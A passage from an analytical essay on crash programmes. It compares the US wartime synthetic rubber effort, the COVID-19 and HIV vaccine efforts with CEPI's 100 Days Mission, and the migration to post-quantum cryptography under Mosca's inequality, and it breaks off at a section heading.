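Synthetic rubber had a more definite deadline than the atomic bomb. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the rubber plantations of South-East Asia. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, estimates that this cut off 97% of American supplies. The United States had used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne). Its stockpile peaked at 634,000 long tons in April 1942, about ten months' supply at that rate.

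Roosevelt asked three men to examine the rubber shortage in August 1942: the financier Bernard Baruch, the physicist Karl Compton, and Conant, who was also helping to run the bomb project. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compares supply with essential needs over the 18 months from July 1942. Stocks and expected imports came to 631,000 tons, while military and other essential needs came to 842,000 tons, with nothing for private cars. At about 47,000 tons a month, the rubber would run out in August 1943. Factories and allies also needed roughly 120,000 tons as working stock, so shortages would begin two or three months earlier.

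The government could postpone this deadline by reducing rubber use. At the committee's urging, it imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol everywhere, although the country as a whole had plenty. The aim was to make the tyres on 27 million cars last longer.

In September 1940 the head of raw materials planning warned Roosevelt that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. Plants started then would have been ready in March 1942, just after Singapore fell. But Jesse Jones, the businessman who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he did not want to waste public money. He later approved a smaller version. In autumn 1941 a fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons of stored rubber, and Jones reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, construction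 had not begun on any plant for butadiene, the hardest ingredient to obtain.

### Ready chemistry and shared knowledge

The programme's main product was Buna S, made from about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. American industry already sold styrene. The Soviet Union had been producing synthetic rubber for more than ten years, and the German company I.G. Farben had developed Buna S well enough for tyres by 1938. Standard Oil of New Jersey had shared patents with I.G. Farben since the 1920s. *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate (Solo, 1959), describes how the companies divided their patents in September 1939, weeks after war broke out in Europe. Standard Oil received the American rights.

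Conant and colleagues judged, without a calculation, that an industry of this size would normally take a dozen years to create. It now had to be built in less than two. Much of the normal delay would have come from waiting for customers and profits, because the plants themselves were quick to build. Woomer (2024), in *Synthetic Rubber*, records that a large plant at Institute, West Virginia, began construction in April 1942 and produced its first butadiene in January 1943.

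Rival companies agreed to exchange patents and technical information soon after Pearl Harbor, and by the end of March 1942 they had settled on a common recipe for synthetic rubber, according to the Library of Congress. A plaque in Akron, Ohio, reproduced in Historical Marker Database's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, praises the "unique spirit" of this cooperation, and ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) quotes an admirer who expects never to see anything like it again.

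The committee saw much less cooperation in 1942 than the plaque suggests. Four large companies knew how to process the new rubber into finished goods, but the government agency in charge took six weeks to pass this knowledge on, after repeated requests. Officials also failed to take up a Soviet offer in February to exchange engineers and information. Solo adds that the patent agreements weakened the companies' incentive to improve the technology. Pooling probably still saved time, since everyone could build plants for the same product.

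### Oil against alcohol

Butadiene can be made from petroleum or alcohol, and the choice between them became a political fight. Standard Oil had designed the programme around petroleum, which was expected to be cheaper after the war. Senators from farming states wanted to use alcohol made from surplus grain. The March 1942 plans allowed for 40,000 tons of rubber a year from alcohol, and pressure from the senators helped raise this to 220,000 tons in May. In July Congress passed a bill to create a separate agency for making rubber from farm and forest products, but Roosevelt vetoed it and appointed Baruch's committee.

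The committee chose speed over a better design. It judged that every process in the programme would eventually work, and it allowed additions but no substitutions. According to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, Jack Madigan, a War Department engineer, had already pushed through a similar freeze that summer.

Field's figures show how the two sources performed.

| Source of butadiene | Rated capacity (tons a year) | Plants opened | Output to June 1944 (tons) |
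|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, three large plants | 220,000 | February to August 1943 | 321,370 |
| Petroleum, five large plants | 250,000 | April 1943 to August 1944 | 64,570 |

Other plants made about 39,000 tons. The alcohol plants were simpler, needed less special steel and equipment, and ran far above their rated capacity. The petroleum plants competed with aviation fuel production for raw materials, parts and workers. According to Solo, alcohol supplied 83% of the butadiene for Buna S in 1943. Alcohol had become a parallel route almost by accident, because people with grain to sell had lobbied for it, and the programme would have failed in its most critical year without it.

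### Output against the plan

The figures from 1942 onwards come from the Polymer Science Learning Center.

| Year | Buna S produced (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | about 230 |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Despite this extraordinary rise, Solo judged the programme a failure by its own standards. The committee had wanted 450,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 and had warned that rubber would run out if output reached only 200,000. Output was even lower than that. Supplies lasted partly because the armed forces accepted smaller allocations and partly because the Allies did not invade France until June 1944.

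Field argues that the rubber shortage itself probably made an invasion in 1943 impossible. He assumes that an invasion would have required the extra rubber that the country used in 1944, about 222,000 tons. Even if the government had used its whole stockpile of natural rubber in 1943, it would have been about 83,000 tons short. The calculation is crude, and the Allies also lacked landing craft and disagreed over strategy, so rubber was at most one of several obstacles.

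By 1944 the shortage was of natural rubber rather than synthetic. More synthetic plants could not fix it, because manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products, and large aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. Unused synthetic rubber piled up while the natural stockpile fell to 94,000 tons. The committee had accepted expert advice that natural rubber would make up no more than 10% of the total, but at the end of the war the share was about 30%.

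### What an earlier start would have bought

Buying natural rubber before the war would have avoided most of these difficulties. According to Field, replacing the programme's entire wartime output would have taken 1.34 million extra tons, costing about $600 million to buy and $180 million to store. The synthetic programme cost $700 million to build and about $1.46 billion to run for two years. Jones had argued that heavy buying would drive up the price, but even at double the price, the stockpile would have cost less than $1.4 billion, against almost $2.2 billion for the synthetic programme. Getting enough rubber would have been a harder problem, because the extra tonnage exceeds all the rubber the United States imported in 1941. Buying would therefore have had to start several years before the war.

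Guayule, a desert shrub that grows in Mexico and the American Southwest and contains good natural rubber, was another option with an even earlier start-by date. In 1930 a young army officer, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it, which would have yielded about 71,000 tons a year, but nothing came of the plan. Congress voted $45 million for guayule in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell. The shrub takes about four years to mature, so farmers would have had to plant it by early 1938 for a full crop to be ready in time. They ploughed most of the wartime crop under before it produced much rubber.

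### Why these programmes could move quickly

The government was the only customer for the bomb and the main buyer of synthetic rubber, so neither programme had to compete on price. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation depended on plants whose fuel had to compete with ordinary oil. Having one main customer also made it easier to decide when a product was good enough.

The bomb's success was easy to recognise because it would either explode or not. The rubber programme had a clear target in tons of Buna S, but from 1944 tonnage no longer measured what the army lacked. A crash programme can meet its target without ending the shortage if planners have chosen the wrong target.

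Both programmes also bypassed normal rules. In early 1940 Standard Oil and the rubber companies had dropped two plans for joint work because they feared prosecution under competition law. After Pearl Harbor the government encouraged them to cooperate. The Manhattan Project had priority for scarce materials and hid its budget from most of Congress. The National Park Service records that the Army gave some families only 30 days to leave their homes. The Army also displaced Native Americans from their traditional lands.

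People put up with such measures because they expected them to end with the war. The intensive phase of each programme lasted about three years.

### The crash programmes that people forget

Lists of crash programmes mostly contain successes, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Suppose governments start 20 such programmes and 6 succeed. If histories mention every success but only one failure in seven, a reader will find 6 successes and 2 failures, and the success rate will seem to be 75% instead of 30%.

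Rubber is a small test case with a fuller record. After Pearl Harbor, the United States ran emergency programmes for synthetic rubber, guayule and wild rubber from Latin America. Planners expected 60,000 tons of wild rubber in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but got 26,200 and 32,800. Many of the 50,000 workers recruited for the harvest died. All three programmes had the same government backing and urgent need, but only synthetic rubber, which had proven technology and factories that could be built within a year, delivered much. Similarly, people rarely cite the search for an HIV vaccine alongside the Manhattan Project as an example of what money and urgency achieve.

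Germany also had a nuclear programme during the war, but it was hardly a crash programme. The German army began organised research in 1939, before any large American effort. According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), officials concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept the work at laboratory scale. The scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The German case is therefore a comparison without a crash programme, and can't be used to estimate how often such programmes fail.

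The V-2 rocket is a better example of failure. Germany spent enormous sums on it, solved the engineering problems and fired about 3,000 rockets at Allied cities, but they had almost no effect on the outcome of the war. The historian Michael Neufeld points out in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) that more people, mostly forced labourers, died making the V-2 than died in its attacks.

The Manhattan Project almost finished too late for the war. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. The scientists had started because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May, before their own bomb was ready, and had never been close to having one. If the war with Japan had also ended a few months earlier, the project might now be remembered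 as a waste of money.

David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued in *Research Policy* in 2010 that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for climate policy. The government was effectively the only customer for a single device, whereas clean energy needs many technologies that millions of people and companies will buy and keep improving. The same objection applies to proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, to the extent that success there depends on many developers adopting many techniques.

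## Vaccines against COVID-19 and HIV

Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in 11 months. Scientists have been looking for an HIV vaccine since 1984 and still do not have one that works well enough to use. Both efforts had a great deal of public money and some of the same people. But scientists knew much more at the start of the COVID-19 effort, and the human immune system copes far better with that virus than with HIV.

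### From genome to authorisation

A vaccine normally passes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 volunteers. Phase II tests doses and immune responses in up to a few hundred. Phase III compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands of people to see whether it prevents disease. Most of the dates below come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a study by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research.

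| Date in 2020 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Scientists in China publish the genome of the virus |
| 22 February | 42 | Moderna has its first batch for trials |
| 16 March | 65 | Moderna starts phase I |
| 23 April | 103 | Pfizer and BioNTech start their first trial |
| 15 May | 125 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | 198 | Both vaccines enter phase III |
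| 9 November | 303 | Pfizer reports that its vaccine works |
| 2 December | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
| 8 December | 332 | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial |
| 18 December | 342 | The United States authorises the Moderna vaccine |

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design for their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome. Nearly all the remaining time went on making and testing the vaccine. Phase III and the British review of Pfizer's vaccine together took 128 days. For earlier vaccines, phase III typically took 26 to 48 months and the review another 12.

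A phase III trial has to run until enough participants have fallen ill, so its length is roughly

cases needed / (people on placebo × rate of infection)

In Pfizer's trial of 43,548 people, 162 on placebo and 8 who had received the vaccine developed COVID-19, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Moderna's trial, with 30,420 participants, found 94%. Both trials produced results within months because the disease was common in the autumn of 2020. If it had been ten times rarer, Pfizer would have needed to pay for about ten times as many participants or wait about ten times as long.

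### What Operation Warp Speed shortened

Operation Warp Speed was an American crash programme, run by the health and defence departments, to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They backed six vaccines made by three methods, much as the Manhattan Project had pursued several routes to bomb material.

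| Vaccine | Method | Days from genome to first authorisation by a leading regulator or the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 326 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 342 |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | Harmless carrier virus | 354 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless carrier virus | 413 |
| Novavax | Purified protein | 706 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Purified protein | over 1,000 |

Purified protein was the only method with a long record, including vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus. American regulators had never licensed a vaccine made by either of the other two methods. But purified protein was also the slowest, and a government that had backed only that method would have waited about a year longer for a vaccine.

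Much of the time saved came from fast-tracking. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing phase II data before starting phase III, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had begun phase III by January 2021 did so before finishing phase I. Companies also ran some animal studies alongside the human trials instead of before them. CEPI estimated that idle time between steps, such as waiting for committees and handovers, fell from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

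The hurry had some drawbacks. One company did not take the time to find the smallest effective dose, and accepted that each injection might contain more vaccine than necessary. When vaccine was scarce, a smaller effective dose would have let the same supply protect more people.

Companies also began large-scale production while their trials were still running, with the government bearing much of the financial risk. Doses were therefore ready when authorisation came, although authorisation itself came no sooner. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but in July 2020 it signed a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Like the price guarantees that the Synthetic Fuels Corporation offered, the contract would have cost taxpayers nothing if the product had failed.

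Pfizer and BioNTech had started their first trial three weeks before Operation Warp Speed existed, so the programme deserves little credit for the date of the first vaccine. It probably did more to help Moderna, whose large trial the government paid for, and to increase the number of doses.

Even so, production fell short. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver by the end of March. Too few factories could fill vials, and trained staff were scarce. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The government gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts, but spending money could not immediately add factories or experienced managers.

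### Research done before 2020

Most of the development took place before the 11 months began. An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a genetic instruction that makes the body's cells produce one protein of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin showed that mRNA injected into mice made their muscles produce a chosen protein. But mRNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found that changing one of its building blocks prevented most of the inflammation. Other groups spent decades developing tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first drug that delivered RNA this way.

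Scientists had also worked out which protein to use. Coronaviruses enter cells using a "spike" protein, which changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the shape it has before entry. In 2017 a group including Barney Graham and Jason McLellan, who had been studying MERS, a deadlier but less contagious coronavirus, reported that two small changes would hold the spike in that shape. Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used the same two changes in their COVID-19 vaccines.

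Some of this preparation was cheap. In 2016 an American government agency promised Moderna up to $125 million for a Zika vaccine, and CEPI later promised up to $19 million for the Oxford group's work on MERS and two other diseases. Together these grants equal about 1% of what Operation Warp Speed committed in 2020. Neither had led to a licensed vaccine by 2020, but the results let the developers use existing safety data instead of repeating every test. One company in Operation Warp Speed already had more than ten animal safety studies of its method.

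HIV research also contributed to the COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 the National Institutes of Health built its COVID-19 trial network largely from existing ones, including the HIV Vaccine Trials Network, which already had clinics, staff and links with volunteers. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine used the same carrier virus that the company was testing in two large HIV trials.

If the count starts in 1990, mRNA vaccines took about 30 years to develop, which is typical of the energy technologies that Gross and colleagues studied. The crash programme covered only the last of those years.

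### Vaccinating the world

Deployment took longer than the 11 months from genome to authorisation. A year after the first dose, 55.9% of the world's people had received at least one dose and 45.5% had received two, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million (a 63% reduction in deaths) based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Excess deaths are probably the better guide, because many poor countries do not record the cause of most deaths.

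Two years later, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) asked in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* what would have happened if vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published. The table combines results from the two studies, which both exclude China.

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated after one year | Deaths prevented in that year (million) | Further deaths prevented by starting in April 2020 (million) |
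|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Low | 4% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All | 38% | 19.8 | 8.3 |

Lower-middle-income countries would have gained most from an earlier start. In India, for example, the Delta variant caused a huge wave of deaths in the spring of 2021, before most people had received a dose. Low-income countries would have gained less because they have younger and smaller populations.

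Vaccination would have started 232 days earlier, so each day gained would have prevented about 36,000 deaths on average. This estimate is probably too high, because the model moves the whole vaccination campaign forward, which assumes that factories could have produced the same quantities eight months sooner. Governments would also have lifted restrictions earlier. When the model includes this, the earlier start prevents 5.8 million deaths instead of 8.3 million, and the average country has 70 fewer days of restrictions. CEPI, which promotes the 100-day goal, helped to fund the study, although the researchers had full control of its design.

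Fairer distribution would also have helped. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports Watson's estimate that meeting the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021 would have saved about 600,000 more lives. If the earlier start had come with more factories and better delivery, it would have prevented 11 million deaths by the end of 2021 instead of 8.3 million.

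Barnsley and colleagues cite estimates that the world spent $99 billion on vaccination in 2021, and a further €35 billion on research and advance purchases. That comes to roughly $7,000 per death prevented, which is very cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services.

### Forty years of HIV trials

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in people began in 1987, only slightly later than she hoped, but the first phase III trial did not start until 1998, and it failed. The table shows the main trials that were large enough to measure efficacy. Most of the figures come from two reviews, *V2-Specific Antibodies in HIV-1 Vaccine Research and Natural Infection* and *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine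 Development*.

| Trial | Where | Participants | Year of result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | Mainly North America | 5,417 | 2003 | No protection |
| VAX003 | Thailand | 2,546 | 2003 | No protection |
| STEP | The Americas and Australia | 3,000 | 2007 | No protection, and possibly a higher risk for some men |
| Phambili | South Africa | 801 of 3,000 planned | 2007 | Stopped because of STEP |
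| RV144 | Thailand | 16,402 | 2009 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 505 | United States | 2,504 | 2013 | No protection |
| HVTN 702 | South Africa | 5,407 | 2020 | No protection |
| Imbokodo | Southern Africa | 2,636 | 2021 | 25% fewer infections, which may be chance |
| Mosaico | The Americas and Europe | 3,900 | 2023 | No protection |

The nine trials enrolled about 42,600 people over 25 years, slightly fewer than Pfizer's COVID-19 trial enrolled in a few months. They were slow partly because HIV infection is much rarer than COVID-19. RV144 took about six years to record 125 infections, 74 among people on placebo and 51 among the vaccinated. Pfizer's trial recorded 170 cases of COVID-19 in less than four months.

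*A Zigzag but Upward Way to Develop an HIV-1 Vaccine* describes three main approaches that researchers tried in turn. They began with vaccines meant to produce antibodies, which bind to a virus before it enters a cell. The vaccines in the VAX003 and VAX004 trials contained single copies of the protein gp120, but on the virus this protein is part of a three-part spike with a different shape. The STEP and Phambili trials instead tested a vaccine meant to train T cells, the immune cells that kill infected cells. Later trials combined both approaches.

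The combination in RV144 gave the only significant protection, though too little for regulators to license it. Researchers then adapted it for South Africa. *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* lists the changes in HVTN 702: proteins from local strains, a different additive to boost the immune response, and five injections instead of four. The new version produced plenty of antibodies but no protection. Imbokodo and Mosaico tested "mosaic" vaccines, which contained proteins that a computer had assembled from many strains. The mosaic vaccines had protected 67% of monkeys against a related virus, according to *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*, but they also failed in people.

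Neither antibody levels nor monkey experiments had predicted how HIV vaccines would perform in human trials. Researchers therefore had to test each idea in thousands of people for several years, and much of what they tried next depended on the result. This gave the search a high serial depth. The South African trial based on RV144 produced its result eleven years after RV144 did.

### Why HIV is a harder target

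Most people who catch COVID-19 recover, which shows that the immune system can clear the virus. A vaccine only has to produce a similar response in advance. But almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so researchers have no natural recovery to imitate and don't know which antibodies would protect people, or at what level.

HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived immune cells within days of infection, where they can remain for life. An HIV vaccine therefore has to prevent nearly every infection from taking hold, whereas COVID-19 vaccines are useful even when they only make the illness milder.

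The virus also changes quickly because it makes frequent errors when it copies its genes. Even one infected person carries many variants, and variants from different continents differ even more. Sugar molecules cover most of the virus's spike and keep antibodies away from the few parts that stay the same. Some infected people produce "broadly neutralising" antibodies that work against many strains. But these usually take years to develop, through a long series of mutations in the cells that make them, which is too late to cure the infection.

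Lack of money does not obviously explain the failure. Governments, charities and companies spent roughly $10 billion on HIV vaccine research between 2007 and 2018, not much less than Operation Warp Speed committed in 2020. More money might have let researchers test more ideas at once, but they still would not have known which immune response to aim for.

Later work has concentrated on broadly neutralising antibodies. Two trials that reported in 2021 gave regular infusions of one such antibody to about two thirds of their 4,623 participants, and a placebo to the rest. The antibody did not reduce infections overall, but it prevented about 75% of infections with the strains most sensitive to it. So a vaccine could protect people if it led their bodies to produce the right mixture of antibodies. Researchers now hope to achieve this with a series of different vaccines, each guiding immune cells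 a step closer to making such antibodies. In a small trial published in 2022, the first step worked in 35 of 36 people. The later steps are much harder, and each depends on the one before.

In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health decided not to renew funding for the two research groups, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that led much of this work. No HIV vaccine had been licensed by 2026.

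### Preventive drugs as another route

Drugs have meanwhile come close to doing what an HIV vaccine would do. Since 2012, people at risk of HIV have been able to take a daily pill to prevent infection, but many find it hard to take one every day. Cabotegravir, approved in the United States in 2021, is injected every two months. Lenacapavir, approved in June 2025, is injected only twice a year.

The drug lenacapavir has prevented HIV infection far better than any HIV vaccine has. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received a standard daily pill. In a second trial, mostly among men who have sex with men, 2 of 2,179 people on lenacapavir became infected.

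The injections are not a full replacement for a vaccine, because protection fades unless people return every six months. They are also expensive, with an American list price of about $28,000 a year, although manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions in 120 poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027. Eswatini and Zambia received the first African supplies in November 2025, five months after the American approval, whereas new preventive drugs used to take years to reach Africa.

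Good drugs also make vaccines harder to test. Researchers cannot ethically withhold the drugs from volunteers, and with fewer infections, a trial must be larger or longer. *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention* notes that PrEPVacc, a vaccine trial in eastern and southern Africa, offered all its volunteers preventive drugs. Researchers stopped the vaccinations in 2023 because the vaccines were unlikely to work.

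### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed that the world should be able to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies endorsed the goal, now called the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. CEPI's *What will it take?* says that if a COVID-19 vaccine had arrived that quickly, the world would have had about 2 million known cases instead of almost 70 million.

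The table shows where CEPI thinks developers could save time. The middle column assumes that every developer copies the fastest methods of 2020 and already has experience with a related virus.

| Stage | COVID-19 (weeks) | Best existing methods (weeks) | 100-day plan (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first batch | 9–14 | 5–7 | 5 |
| Early human trials | 13–19 | 13–15 | 8 |
| Phase III | 16 | 15 | after first use |
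| Application and review | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Better organisation alone would reduce the total to 250 to 300 days. Most of the remaining saving would come from not waiting for phase III. Regulators would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk once early trials showed a good immune response, and researchers would measure its efficacy while it was in use.

In 2020, China and Russia took the risk of authorising vaccines before they had phase III results. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July, 193 days after the virus's genome was published, and Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August. By not waiting for phase III results, China authorised a vaccine more than four months before Britain did. Sinopharm's vaccine later proved effective, and the World Health Organization approved it for emergency use in May 2021.

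A regulator following the 100-day plan might have authorised either of two HIV vaccines that failed in trials. The vaccine in HVTN 702 produced strong immune responses but did not protect participants, and the one in STEP may have made some men more vulnerable to infection. The plan is therefore reasonable only for viruses where scientists already know which immune response protects people. CEPI says the plan should go ahead only with the right safeguards in place.

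The 100-day goal for vaccines requires a lot of work before any outbreak. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans, and CEPI wants researchers to develop and test a prototype vaccine for each of the most dangerous families. Trial networks and factories would have to be on standby. The 100 days are therefore only the last part of a lead time that starts years earlier. They end when a vaccine is ready for first use, well before most people can get it.

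The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is still out of reach in many areas. Of the vaccines for the priority diseases it tracks, only one for mpox moved into phase III during the year it reviewed. Hantaan virus, which causes a severe fever with kidney failure, had no approved vaccine or drug and none in human trials. One reason for the slow progress is that researchers can measure efficacy only where people are catching the disease, so late-stage trials tend to wait for outbreaks. Another is research funding, which fell by 29% in 2024 for the priority diseases other than COVID-19. The US government was the largest funder for ten of the 13 diseases.

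### How readiness is lost

In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA projects, including work on an inhalable vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and wanted to fund other methods. The COVID-19 vaccines are much less effective at preventing infection than they were in 2020, because the virus has changed and immunity fades. But they still reduce severe illness, and the main advantage of mRNA vaccines in a new pandemic is how quickly they can be made.

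The department valued the projects at $500 million. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid out, which would make the actual loss of funding smaller. Moderna and Pfizer still make mRNA vaccines, and Moderna has opened factories in Britain, Canada and Australia. The United States therefore still has the technology, but it has lost unfinished vaccines, and if the cuts continue it will lose some of the teams that know how to adapt them. France had a similar problem with reactors after a 16-year pause, although it still had the drawings.

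Other funders can replace part of the money that one government withdraws. In May 2025 the health department had also cancelled Moderna's contracts for a bird flu vaccine, worth up to $766 million. In December CEPI offered up to $54 million for a phase III trial of the vaccine. Bird flu was already spreading among American cattle and poultry, yet global spending on research into vaccines, drugs and tests for the H5N1 strain was only about $50 million in 2024, roughly the same as for SARS and MERS before COVID-19.

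## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Encrypted messages sent today may become readable in the 2030s. An eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them once someone builds a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of atoms or electrical circuits. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. The main kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve them quickly. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, rely on the same problems. Ciphers such as AES, which scramble messages once both sides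 have a key, are much less vulnerable and can stay. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to replace the rest. It runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan from the American standards agency NIST, use them to argue for an immediate start. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *Z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. It is already too late to protect all the data if

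*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 12 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 15. The secrecy period and the replacement time add up to 22 years, so the hospital is seven years late. It will lose the secrecy of the records it sends between years 5 and 12. Records sent in year 5 are still sensitive in year 15, and the hospital switches off the last old system in year 12.

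Rearranging the inequality gives a start-by date of *Z* − *Y* − *X*, which is the usual subtraction with the years of secrecy in place of the response lag. Even after a complete migration, old recordings remain dangerous until their contents no longer matter, much as old CFCs keep destroying ozone until they decay.

| Secrecy needed (*X*) | Migration (*Y*) | Machine arrives (*Z*) | Start-by date | Years of traffic exposed if work starts now |
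|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 15 | 7 years ago | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 15 | 1 year ago | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 years ago | 12 |
| 25 | 12 | 15 | 22 years ago | 22, including 10 already past |
| 0 | 12 | 15 | year 3 | 0 |

A crash programme can shorten *Y*, but nothing can shorten *X*. In the fourth row, even an instant migration would leave ten years of old traffic exposed. Even when the migration will finish late, each year cut from it protects another year of data.

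The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that someone records everything and that the migration protects nothing until it is complete. An organisation can do much better than it suggests by moving its longest-lived secrets first.

The last row applies to logins and most other uses of signatures. An attacker can forge a login only if they can break the system at that moment, so collecting data in advance doesn't help. Moody and colleagues note an exception for devices whose signature-checking code can't be changed after manufacture. If such a device may still be in use when a quantum computer can break the old signatures, it needs the new ones when it is made.

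### Research, standards and replacement

| Stage | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Research, counted from Shor's discovery | 1994–2016 | 22 |
| NIST's competition and first standards | 2016–2024 | 8 |
| Replacement in the most sensitive US federal systems | 2024–2031 | 7 (planned) |
| Replacement in other federal systems | 2024–2035 | 11 (planned) |

If the decision to act dates from 2016, the lead time is therefore 15 to 19 years, before adding any years of secrecy.

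NIST started with 82 proposed algorithms from groups in 25 countries, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). Cryptographers then spent several rounds trying to break each other's schemes. In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. More money would probably have shortened this stage only a little, because nobody can prove that such a scheme is secure, and confidence in it comes mostly from capable people trying for years to break it and failing.

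Replacement usually takes longer than standard-setting. According to Moody and colleagues, in past cases a new standard took 10 to 20 years to reach full use. Much of the work has to happen in order. Engineers first revise the protocols that computers use to communicate, then update software libraries and security chips, and then the organisations that issue digital certificates make their own changes. Many applications can switch only after that. The new keys are also larger. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for an exchange with ML-KEM, against 64 with a modern elliptic curve. Some older equipment can't handle messages of that size.

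Web browsing has moved to post-quantum cryptography fastest. Patton and Schwabe report that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, has offered post-quantum key exchange since 2022. By March 2025 more than 35% of the human traffic on its network used it, and the share passed half that October. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically, so a few decisions were enough to reach hundreds of millions of people. Post-quantum signatures are much further behind, and Cloudflare began its main push on them only in 2025.

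Other organisations have been slower. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* describes a review of 24 large federal agencies' preparations, which Congress's auditors made public in October 2026. No agency had done all three of the tasks of fully listing its vulnerable encryption, working out the cost of replacing it and testing the new methods. The auditors blamed a shortage of cryptography experts and poor procedures. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7 billion over ten years, a small sum for the US government. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to be ready in good time.

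### How long earlier migrations took

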